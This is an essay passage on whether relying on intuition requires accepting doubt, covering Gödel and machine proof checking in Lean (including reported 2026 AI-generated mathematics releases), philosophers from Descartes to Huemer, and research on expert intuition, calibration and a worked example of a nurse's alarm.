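Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. He believed the first, but admitted that he could not prove it. He allowed that scientists studying the brain might one day establish that it works like a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Turing had defined. Lucas also qualified his argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes him in 1990 as offering not a "simple knock-down proof" but a method for refuting each proposed machine. In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

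The argument therefore doesn't prove that mathematical insight exceeds any machine. Gödel's theorems do show that no single formal system of this kind can replace all mathematical judgement. But they apply to whoever uses the system, and a person who doubts its consistency can't remove that doubt by studying G more closely.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Although no formal system can prove every truth, a machine can still check the proofs that people or programs find. Factoring illustrates the difference between finding and checking. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work. If someone says that 83 and 97 came to her in a dream, anyone can confirm the answer in a minute by multiplying them, regardless of how she found it.

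Lean is a proof assistant, a program that does this kind of checking for mathematics. A user writes a statement in Lean's exact language and then supplies a proof. She may use search routines to fill in steps, but they have to produce a complete formal proof. A comparatively small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that proof against a fixed set of rules, which are the same whether the proof came from a professor, a student or a neural network. A faulty search routine may fail to find a proof, but a correctly working kernel will still reject a false step.

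People can rely on the result of an opaque process if they have a transparent way to check it. They can know that a proof is valid without understanding how a network found it, so it may not matter that the network's reasons are as hard to state as Poincaré's on the omnibus. Few judgements outside mathematics can be checked this way, so people who audit AI systems usually need other methods.

OpenAI has used such checks on a large scale. In August 2026 it published solutions, generated by its model Astra, to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the release included Lean proofs of all ten with a "sorry" count of zero. Lean users write "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof and carry on, so a count of zero means the proofs contain no such gaps. A reader should also check that the proofs don't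 rely on convenient extra axioms.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by another model, one that it has not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took computing equivalent to about three hours on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds, citing *Scientific American*, that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

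OpenAI's claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately in a reasonable time. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the main claims and that the independent panel OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. The panel had asked companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish them for this release. Without the prompts, readers can still check whether a proof is valid, but they can't judge how much help the model had.

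Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI removed three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. About 42% of the main results then had a Lean version. OpenAI says that results without one may contain errors, and it plans to add more Lean versions.

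These early corrections are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because hardly anyone could have read hundreds of research papers in a day. For the results that have no formal proof, specialists still have to read the argument line by line. In *Our First Proof submissions*, a post about an earlier set of research problems, OpenAI wrote that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors, because the next line no longer follows.

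### Axioms, definitions and worthwhile questions

A machine-checked proof can still reach a false conclusion, because the checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms. Every statement follows from inconsistent axioms, and even consistent axioms can be false. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, and that someone adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the new system is still consistent, although its new axiom is false. A machine could still check proofs in this system. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms because they seem right and because no one has found a contradiction in them despite long use, but neither reason is a proof.

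Someone also has to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "not divisible by 2". The statement becomes trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would correctly accept a short proof. Lean's own conventions can mislead in subtler ways. In its natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0, and a reader who overlooks this may think a theorem is stronger than it is. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* similarly notes that specialists still have to judge the translation of the ten August results from ordinary mathematics into code.

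Proof cannot fully replace this judgement, because one side of the comparison is an informal idea. In the 1930s, for example, mathematicians wanted to define exactly which calculations a person can carry out purely mechanically. Alonzo Church proposed one definition, Gödel adapted another from Jacques Herbrand, and Turing described his idealised machines. Mathematicians proved that all three definitions pick out the same calculations, but proving this could not show that any of them matches the informal idea. Feferman recounts that the first two did not convince Gödel, and that Turing's account persuaded people because it started from the simplest steps a human clerk takes when following rules.

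The check also does not show whether a result is worth having. Techno-Science notes that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important. A machine could print true sums for ever, beginning with 1 + 1 = 2, and every one would pass. Turing said in a footnote that he was leaving out the "most important faculty", which distinguishes interesting topics from others. OpenAI chose the problems it gave its model and decided which results were significant enough to publish, and other mathematicians will have to decide whether they agree.

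Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. The nineteenth-century mathematician Felix Klein said that a subject was not exhausted until it had become intuitively evident. Chudnoff illustrates the difference with the fact that every non-empty collection of natural numbers has a smallest member. A student can follow a formal proof of this and accept the conclusion. If she then pictures the numbers marked on a line, she can see that one of them must be furthest to the left. The August release came with a 249-page manuscript. Lean can verify that the ten formal proofs are valid, but mathematicians will have to find pictures like this for themselves.

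## Does relying on intuition mean accepting doubt?

A proof checker can confirm some of a mathematician's intuitions, but a nurse or a fire commander usually has to act without such a check. Relying on intuition therefore seems to require them to accept some doubt. René Descartes would have disagreed, because he thought that a genuine intuition could not be wrong.

### Descartes on intuition without doubt

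Descartes, in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, defines intuition as something an attentive mind conceives so easily and distinctly "as to leave no room for doubt". His examples are that he exists, that he thinks, that a triangle has just three sides and that a globe has a single surface. He excludes conjecture and the evidence of the senses, so sensing that someone is tired from their voice on the telephone, or that a baby is sick from how it looks, would not qualify.

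Descartes thought that reasoning also depends on intuition. To conclude that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1, a person has to see that both sums make 4, and also that the conclusion follows. In a longer argument, she cannot see all the steps at once and has to trust her memory of the earlier ones. He therefore considered intuition more certain than deduction, and advised readers to go through a long argument repeatedly until they could almost take it in at a glance.

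Paul (2022) explains in *Cartesian intuition* that Descartes meant two things by saying that intuition leaves no room for doubt. While someone sees a truth clearly, she cannot help believing it, and it would be irrational for her to doubt it. In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes allowed that she might doubt it later, when she only remembers having seen it clearly, because a deceiving God might have made her so that even her clearest perceptions were false. Descartes tried to remove this worry by proving that God exists and is no deceiver. Antoine Arnauld, who read the work before publication, objected that the proof seems to rely on the same clear perceptions that the worry had called into question.

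Part of Descartes's disagreement with later writers is about the word "intuition". Almost all philosophers who write about intuition today accept that it is fallible, according to Paul, but they also count as intuitions claims that strike someone only dimly as true. Descartes counted only the completely clear ones. His narrower definition doesn't help a person who feels certain, because she still has to decide whether she has a real intuition or something that only feels like one. For example, most people feel sure that no curve can pass through every point of a square, but Peano proved that one can.

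### Peirce's real doubt and paper doubt

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attacked Descartes on this point in 1868. In *Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man*, he uses "intuition" to mean knowledge that does not depend on earlier knowledge of the same thing. He asks whether we could recognise an intuition just by examining it. He argues that our only evidence is that we feel able to, and that education or old associations might have produced that feeling.

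Peirce gives several cases in which people make this mistake. In one, a conjuror takes two solid rings that are already linked, talks about them as if they were separate and pretends to join them. A spectator sitting close by is ready to swear that he saw the rings go together. Another case is the eye's blind spot. If you close your left eye, look steadily at the left-hand of two coins and slide the other towards it, the second coin vanishes at one point. Yet there seems to be no hole in what you see, because the mind fills in the gap.

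Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, concludes that people have no power of intuition. The rings and the coins don't show this, since people might have intuitions they can't reliably recognise. But Peirce also argues that unnoticed inference can explain everything people attribute to intuition, so we needn't suppose a special faculty. He doesn't deny the ability Simon's cook has. He says we recognise our friends by appearances we cannot name, and takes this to be reasoning that has become too easy to notice.

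Peirce thought that Descartes had doubted far too freely. He wrote that we have to begin with the beliefs we actually hold, which include such judgements, and should doubt one only when we find a positive reason to. He compared beginning with universal doubt to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole, because the doubter will not be satisfied until he has recovered the beliefs he gave up.

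Peirce held that real doubt affects what people do. In *Of the Difference between Doubt & Belief*, an 1872 manuscript, he gives the example of the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths on their leader's orders because they believed obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. If they had doubted it, they would have acted differently. In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) describes belief as a habit and doubt as the loss of one, and asks scornfully whether writing "I doubt" on a piece of paper counts as doubting.

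Descartes's defenders reply that he never claimed to feel such doubts. According to Agler's *Polanyi and Peirce on the Critical Method*, they say he needed only a reason why a belief might be false, and that Peirce uses the word "doubt" differently. Agler thinks Peirce had a better objection, which is that Descartes never asked how he could tell whether he had a genuine reason for doubt or only thought he had one. If he had doubted that too, he would have had nothing left to build on.

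Someone can have no reason to doubt any particular belief she holds and still have reason to suspect that at least one is mistaken. Suppose she holds 100 unrelated beliefs, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so she should expect at least one mistake. Peirce is less convincing when he dismisses this kind of suspicion as make-believe. He himself wrote in 1868 that his conclusions about intuition were not certain, and then reasoned from them.

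### Polanyi on doubt and commitment

Polanyi (1958) devotes a chapter of *Personal Knowledge* to criticising doubt. One of his arguments, as Agler explains it, is that doubting one belief means relying on others. A juror who doubts a witness relies on her understanding of English, her memory of the testimony and her ideas about how liars behave. Even if she says only that the case remains unproved, she is assuming something about what would prove it. If she gave up all these beliefs at once, she could not investigate anything. Polanyi thought that universal doubt would reduce people to "a state of stupor".

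He also accused sceptics of doubting only what they already disliked. The Inquisition doubted Galileo and charged him with rashness, and in 1950 Pope Pius XII warned Catholics that evolution was still unproven. Rationalists such as Bertrand Russell recommended doubt, but they did not side with the Church in either case.

Polanyi's argument shows that nobody can usefully doubt everything at once, but not that any particular belief is beyond doubt. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any one plank while standing on the others, but they can't take up all the planks together.

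A system of beliefs can also make its own faulty beliefs hard to find. Polanyi illustrated this with the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. When the oracle contradicted itself, they might say that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo. Each explanation relied on other beliefs in the same system. Polanyi pointed out that scientists also explain away awkward results, often with good reason.

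Polanyi concluded that knowing involves commitment. According to the Gifford Lectures' summary of the lectures behind his book *Personal Knowledge*, he held that a claim can count as knowledge only if it could have been false. Whoever makes the claim risks being wrong and means it to hold for everyone. A nurse who tells a doctor that a baby is ill is making a claim about the baby, not just reporting her own state of mind, and she may be wrong.

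Polanyi thought that commitment of this kind contributes more to discovery than doubt does. Agler notes that one of Polanyi's examples is Columbus, who acted on an existing belief and reached America. But Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, and the scholars who doubted his figures were right. He survived because America lay between Europe and Asia. A list of bold discoverers also leaves out people who were equally committed and found nothing, so it can't show how often boldness leads to discovery.

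### Newman's converging reasons

John Henry Newman, an English theologian and later a cardinal, thought people could rightly be certain of something without a formal proof. In *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870), he pointed out that his readers were all certain that Great Britain is an island, though few had sailed round it. They had learned it as children and seen it on maps, nobody had ever contradicted it, and much of what they knew about the country's history took it for granted. None of these reasons proves it alone, but together they leave no sensible person in doubt.

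Newman called the ability to judge when such reasons are enough the illative sense, from a Latin word for drawing a conclusion. He thought the reasons are often too many and too slight to set out as a formal argument. For example, a countryman who is good at predicting the weather may be unable to explain why he expects a fine day. Newman also repeated the judge Lord Mansfield's advice to a man about to become a judge in the colonies, which was to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would certainly be wrong.

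Peirce had made a similar point two years earlier in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, where he wrote that reasoning should be less like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link, and more like a cable made of many thin fibres. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that they are all sound is only about 35%. Now suppose that ten independent clues point to the same conclusion, and that each is twice as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If the odds were even at first, each clue doubles them, and after ten clues they are 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A single clue would raise the probability only to 67%.

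But the clues have to be independent. If ten people tell us that a shop has closed and all of them heard it from the same neighbour, we have little more than one person's word. Many of the reasons Newman's readers had for thinking that Britain is an island also went back to the same surveys and charts. Anyone using the illative sense therefore has to judge how far the reasons overlap as well as how strong each one is, and can be wrong about both.

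Even odds of 1,024 to 1 are not certainty, and Newman accepted that a gap remains. He compared the reasons to a polygon inside a circle, which gets closer to the circle as it gains sides but never becomes one. He thought a person may still assent fully. John Locke had argued that people should believe a claim only as firmly as the evidence supports it. Newman replied that we believe without reservation that Britain is an island. He was right about how people think, but this doesn't show that they are entitled to drop the reservation, and keeping it matters when a mistake would do serious harm.

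Newman thought a person could be certain without being infallible. He was certain of what he had done the day before, although his memory sometimes failed him. He also imagined seeing a figure among trees by moonlight and becoming certain, as he approached, that it was a man, then reaching out his arm and finding only a shadow. He thought he could still be certain that it was a shadow, despite his first mistake. That seems right after one mistake, but someone who had taken ten shadows for men should be less sure that the next figure is a man.

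### Abraham on truth without certainty

Unlike Newman, who wanted to keep certainty while doing without proof, Abraham gives up both but not truth. In his book *Truth and Unstable*, he argues that fundamentalists and postmodern sceptics both expect truth to come with certainty. Fundamentalists claim to have certainty, while sceptics see that nobody has it and conclude that nobody can claim to know the truth. Abraham proposes relying on intuition while remaining open to criticism.

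Abraham is right that truth and certainty are different. A forecaster who says it will rain tomorrow, but is only 80% sure, has still made a true forecast if it rains. The distinction leaves room for a position between dogmatism and scepticism, but it doesn't show that any particular intuition is true. Abraham claims to have shown only that we are not forced to agree with the sceptic, not that the sceptic is wrong.

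In *Intuition*, an online exchange from 2017, Abraham answers a reader who accepts this for the intuition that the sun will rise tomorrow but not for intuitions about values. The reader says that in the middle of the twentieth century, many Japanese people thought it a supreme value to die for the emperor, while people in Western countries put equality and liberty first. Both groups could claim that intuition had led them to the truth, although each had learned its values from its own society.

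Abraham replies that people agree more than this suggests. Everyone accepts that murder and theft are wrong and that it is good to help others, and fascist outlooks soon fade. Someone who feels that those who disagree with him about morality are mistaken doesn't have to give up that feeling. But people who agree that murder is wrong may still disagree about which killings are murder. And Japan's emperor worship lost its official standing after a military defeat, but winning a war doesn't show that the winner's values are right.

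In 2019, another reader strengthened the objection in an exchange that Abraham published as *Thoughts Following the Book "Truth and Not Stable"*. The reader pointed out that someone without proof must judge how much weight each reason deserves. If Shimon failed literature and Reuven passed, Reuven will probably do better in a composition exam, but it is hard to say how much we should bet on it. In complicated questions, these weights can decide the answer, and culture and personal bias can influence them. The same problem affects Newman's illative sense, which has to weigh many small reasons at once.

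Abraham answers mainly by extending his argument from the five measurements. Experiments keep confirming predictions that rest on unproved assumptions, so he concludes that intuition is more than a guess. He also concludes that we may reasonably use it for values, where we cannot run experiments. He compares this to discovering gravity on Earth and assuming that it also works on the Moon.

The reader objected that an experiment can force scientists to change their minds whatever culture they come from, and that nothing similar happens with values. Germany had more advanced science in 1942 than in 1920, but not better values. Abraham accepted a difference of degree, but said that we have to learn from the fields where we get feedback because we have no other choice.

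The reader's argument is stronger, because success with one sort of intuition is little evidence of success with another. A chick sexer who is right 98% of the time may be hopeless at judging horses. Experiments have also refuted many scientific intuitions, such as that heavy objects must fall faster than light ones, so the ones that remain have passed a test that was never applied to intuitions about values. The comparison with the Moon is weaker than it looks, since Newton checked his theory of gravity against the Moon's orbit.

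Abraham is right, though, that a belief can come from someone's upbringing and still be true, like the multiplication tables most people learned at school. He suggests that a religious education may help people notice something that others miss. But a secular person could say the same about her own education, and, as Peirce argued, neither can tell just by examining an intuition whether it came from insight or habit. If people with different upbringings have opposite intuitions, each has some reason to be less confident, although one may still be right.

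A further objection is that Abraham's view resembles the fundamentalism he rejects. In *Questions about the Book Truth and Unstable*, he responds to a reader who notices that he explains some disagreements about values as a kind of blindness. A fundamentalist can say the same of anyone who doesn't share his faith. Abraham agrees that he and the fundamentalist both accept some claims without proof, but he argues that science and reason have to do this too. Unlike a fundamentalist, he is willing to change his mind in response to criticism. He won't be persuaded merely because an atheist doesn't see what he sees, but he will listen carefully to her arguments and give up his position if they convince him.

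This difference is real if people behave as Abraham describes. But most people believe they would give in to a good argument, and which arguments seem good to them depends partly on their own intuitions. Peirce set a stricter standard. He wrote that if disciplined and open-minded people examine a theory carefully and reject it, its author ought to begin to doubt it.

Someone who says others are blind to something should be able to show that she sees it. A person with normal sight can do this for a colour-blind friend. The friend secretly marks the backs of some red and green cards and shuffles them, and she repeatedly sorts them correctly by looking at the fronts. He still can't see the difference, but he now has good reason to believe there is one. A person who claims to perceive a moral or religious truth usually has no comparable test.

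### Does a missing proof mean doubt?

Descartes, Peirce, Polanyi, Newman and Abraham disagree about how much certainty people can have. The general argument that intuition brings doubt with it goes like this:

1. A person who relies on an intuition cannot fully justify it when asked.
2. If she cannot fully justify a judgement, it may be wrong.
3. If a judgement may be wrong, anyone who relies on it must accept doubt about it.
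4. So anyone who relies on an intuition must accept doubt about it.

The first step follows from the definition of intuition. The second is true of almost any judgement people make, though perhaps not of Descartes's "I exist", which nobody can think falsely. The third depends on what "doubt" means.

If accepting doubt means admitting fallibility, the third step is true by definition and the argument works. But people are also fallible in judgements they can justify. An accountant who can explain every line of a long calculation may still have misread a figure. The nurse and the accountant should both admit that they could be wrong, but neither has to feel any less sure.

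The third step fails if accepting doubt means lowering one's confidence. Suppose the accountant's calculation has 20 steps and she has a 99% chance of getting each one right. Her chance of making no mistakes is about 82%. If an experienced colleague can glance at similar accounts and spot the problem 95% of the time, his unexplained judgement deserves more confidence than her explained one. Giving reasons can also make a judgement worse, as it did for the basketball fans who analysed their predictions. Explained reasoning is often more accurate than intuition, but we have to check each case.

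Other people can check reasons, which is an advantage the argument misses. Suppose 80 of 100 explained judgements are right. A colleague reads the explanations, accepts all the right judgements and catches half of the 20 mistakes. Of the 90 judgements that remain, 80 are right, or about 89%. If the judgements were unexplained, nobody could improve them in this way, so they would stay at 80%. Someone with an intuition therefore misses a chance to become more confident, but that isn't a reason to be less confident than before.

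The argument also fails if accepting doubt means suspending judgement, because nobody can rely on a judgement while withholding it. If the mere possibility of error were enough reason to suspend judgement, we would have to suspend it on almost everything, including whether this argument is sound.

### Huemer on what seems true

The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a reason for doubt. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater. For example, if a friend sounds tired on the telephone, the caller has some justification for believing that he is. She would have a defeater if she learned that he had just slept for ten hours, or that the line makes everyone sound tired. Being unable to explain her judgement is not a defeater by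 itself. Huemer later defended moral intuitions in the same way.

Paul describes a similar view from the philosopher John Bengson, who says an intuition presents a claim as true. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan reportedly saw at once that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Other people can consider the same claim without it seeming true to them. Bengson holds that an intuition gives a person some justification as long as she has no reason to question it, and that a clear intuition gives more than a hazy one. Paul finds a similar idea in Descartes, who allowed that less than perfectly clear perceptions give reasons for belief that later doubts can defeat.

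Huemer argues that his critics can't avoid relying on how things seem. If they reject his principle because an objection to it seems convincing, they are trusting an appearance. This is a good reply to someone who says appearances never justify anything. But a critic could trust some appearances and not others. She might accept what she sees in good light, for example, but remain cautious about moral intuitions.

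Huemer's principle also provides only "some" justification, which doesn't settle whether the caller should be 55% or 95% sure. For value intuitions, it makes possible defeaters matter more than the lack of proof. A person raised to revere the emperor may have some justification for that attitude at first. If he then learns that people raised elsewhere feel just as strongly that no man deserves such reverence, he has a reason to reconsider.

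The philosopher Peter Markie raised a difficulty for Huemer's principle with an example about two people panning for gold. The same pebble seems to both of them to be a nugget. One has learned to recognise gold, but it seems that way to the other only because he badly wants to find some. If the second man doesn't know that his hopes are affecting what he sees, then under Huemer's principle he also has some justification for believing the pebble is gold. Huemer's defenders can say that he is reasoning as well as he can from how things look to him, but anyone thinking of buying the pebble would still want to know which of the two had identified it.

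## How much should a particular intuition be doubted?

A sensible buyer of the prospectors' pebble would ask how each man had learned to recognise gold and how often he had been right, rather than which of them felt surer that it was gold. Two psychologists who began with opposite opinions of expert intuition came to recommend much the same questions.

### Regular cues and enough practice

Daniel Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each man and could foresee how he would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Gary Klein had spent his career studying fire commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions impressed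 him. When they wrote a paper together, Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions that skilled intuition needs:

- The situation must offer regular cues, which are signs with a stable connection to what is happening or about to happen. Nobody has to be able to name them.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn the cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

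Newborn intensive care meets both conditions fairly well. An infection changes a baby before the blood test turns positive, and a nurse who has seen many sick babies has had a chance to learn the early signs. A stock trader may have just as much practice but no such signs to learn, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

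Kahneman and Klein say the same of long-term political forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for years and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. He later found that some amateurs were consistently good at forecasting events up to about a year ahead, so the pessimistic conclusion applies mainly to the long term.

A cue can be regular and still give only a probable answer. A good poker player loses many hands that she was right to play, but her skill shows in her winnings over thousands of hands.

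In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop expertise. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's intuition deserves trust on a particular question.

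Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. These conditions are easier to apply after the event. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term politics is unpredictable partly because experts fail to predict it, so it would be circular to then explain the experts' failure by saying that politics is unpredictable. We need separate evidence of regular cues, such as a formula that predicts the outcome or a known mechanism like infection. The condition of "enough practice" is also vague, since a child learns to recognise cats from a few examples and a chess master needs about 10,000 hours.

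### Fire commanders

Klein's own evidence came from interviews with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted in more than one way. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew and did what usually worked. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. The officers often denied having made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

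Commanders who work like this can still check their first idea. Kahneman and Klein describe them imagining how a plan would unfold in the building in front of them. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix the problem, they went on to the next most plausible plan.

A firefighter once led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at the back, where the fire seemed to be coming from. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement underneath them. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between this fire and the house fires he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together.

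The story shows how a sense of danger that nobody can explain may rest on real cues. It can't show how often such feelings are right, because people are more likely to tell an interviewer about a floor that collapsed than about one that held. Fire commanders seem to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but Klein and colleagues say they were studying how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. They did find errors of judgement in some incidents.

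### Kind and wicked environments

Even a lot of feedback doesn't help if it is misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gave the example of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. He believed the tongue was the best guide, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and the patients then fell ill. But he was infecting them himself, because he did not wash his hands between patients. Since every case seemed to confirm his skill, more experience could only make him more confident.

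Hogarth called a learning environment like this "wicked", as opposed to a "kind" one, where feedback is plentiful and accurate. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained. An emergency-room physician works in a more wicked environment because he often doesn't find out what happened to patients after they left.

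Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the idea more exact by comparing the cases from which someone learned with the cases she now has to judge. The environment is kind if they match, apart from random differences, and wicked if they differ in some systematic way. They use the example of a manager who hires people with the help of a test, and who could go wrong in several ways:

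- She hires only applicants who score above 10, so she never finds out how the others would have done.
- She gives the people she hires excellent mentors. They do well, and she credits the test.
- The local university lowers its standards without her noticing, so the new applicants are unlike the old ones.

A person may be unable to detect any of this by reflecting on her experience, because she cannot remember cases she never saw. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, point out that much learning is tacit and that people rarely notice the conditions in which they learn. An outsider who asks which cases the manager never saw may find the flaw more easily than she can.

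Hogarth and colleagues note that chance may make predictions worse in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. But chance errors, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel out as someone sees more cases. Hogarth and Soyer built a kind environment on purpose by letting people watch a simulation produce one outcome after another. These people then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that others usually get wrong.

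### The feeling of being right

A person might judge an intuition by how confident she feels, instead of investigating how she learned it. A well-known puzzle shows why this is risky. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of the students at top American universities get this wrong, and around 90% at some less selective ones. Checking the answer takes seconds, but many people evidently feel no need to.

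In experiments published in 2011, the psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind and rate how right it felt, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. As *Dunning-Kruger Effect* recounts, answers that came faster felt more right. People also spent less time reconsidering the answers that felt right, and changed them less often. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, changed how long it took people to enter an answer, and this made no difference to how right it felt. The feeling seems to depend on how quickly the answer comes to mind.

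Speed is a reasonable sign that an intuition is right when someone has had good practice, since familiar problems bring quick answers. But trick questions can too. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) conclude that confidence doesn't always match accuracy well but still governs how much effort people make. Someone who wrongly feels sure of an answer is therefore less likely to check it.

Confidence is still of some use, however. In 2013 Wim De Neys and colleagues found that people who answered ten cents were less sure than people answering a version of the puzzle without the trap. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that people who solved such puzzles were usually more confident about them than about easy questions. The suggested reason is that they had noticed the tempting answer and rejected it. If so, asking someone which other answers she considered is more useful than asking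 how sure she feels.

Kahneman and Klein add that people become confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. This makes it easy to treat overlapping clues as independent, for example when ten reports all started with the same neighbour.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. To measure a forecaster's calibration, a researcher takes all the days on which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain and counts how many were wet. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rained on about 30% of them. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler did this with American forecasters in the 1970s and found that the stated chances of rain were very close to the actual frequencies.

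Physicians did much worse in a study that Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published in 1981. The physicians examined about 1,500 patients with coughs and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia, and X-rays then showed who had it. Of the patients given a nearly 90% chance, only about one in five had pneumonia. The physicians may have erred on the high side because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but a gap this large is hard to explain by caution alone.

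Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 physicians written cases to diagnose. The physicians got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was only slightly lower on the harder ones (6.4 out of 10, compared with 7.2).

Forecasters probably do better partly because they state a number, see the weather the next day and do this hundreds of times a year. Physicians rarely write down a probability, so even when they learn the diagnosis they have no forecast to compare it with. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

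### What a nurse's alarm is worth

Suppose that a nurse senses infection in 80% of infected babies, but also in 10% of healthy ones. If 2% of the babies on her ward are infected, 1,000 babies would divide up like this:

| | Nurse is worried | Nurse is not worried | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infected | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Healthy | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

She worries about 114 babies, and 16 of them are infected, so her worry is justified about 14% of the time. Many people would guess 80%, but that is the share of infected babies that worry her. The correct figure is much lower because healthy babies are so common that even the small percentage of them that worry her outnumber all the infected ones.

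A doctor would be making a serious mistake by ignoring the nurse. The nurse's alarm raises a baby's chance of infection from 2% to 14%, and no alarm lowers it to less than 0.5%. If a test could find every infection, testing only the babies who worry the nurse would take about seven tests for each infected baby found, compared with 50 for testing the whole ward. Testing after an alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one infection early outweighs the expense and discomfort of about seven tests, which it almost certainly does for an illness that can kill within days.

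Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one detects 90% of infections and gives a positive result for 5% of healthy babies, and that its mistakes are independent of the nurse's. After her alarm, the chance of infection is about 75% if the test is positive and about 1.7%, close to the average for the ward, if it is negative.

The calculation uses how often the nurse catches infections, how often she raises false alarms and how common infection is, so we can do it without knowing why she was worried. If she moved to a ward where 20% of the babies were infected, and her rates of catches and false alarms stayed the same, two-thirds of her alarms would be right. So how much to doubt her depends on how common infection is as well as on her skill.

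The figures here are invented, and a hospital would have to collect its own. It needs to test some babies who don't worry her as well as those who do, or it will never discover the four she missed, just as the hiring manager never learns about the applicants she rejected. If doctors give antibiotics at every alarm without testing first, the babies who recover will seem to prove her right whether or not they were infected.

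### Cummins's dilemma

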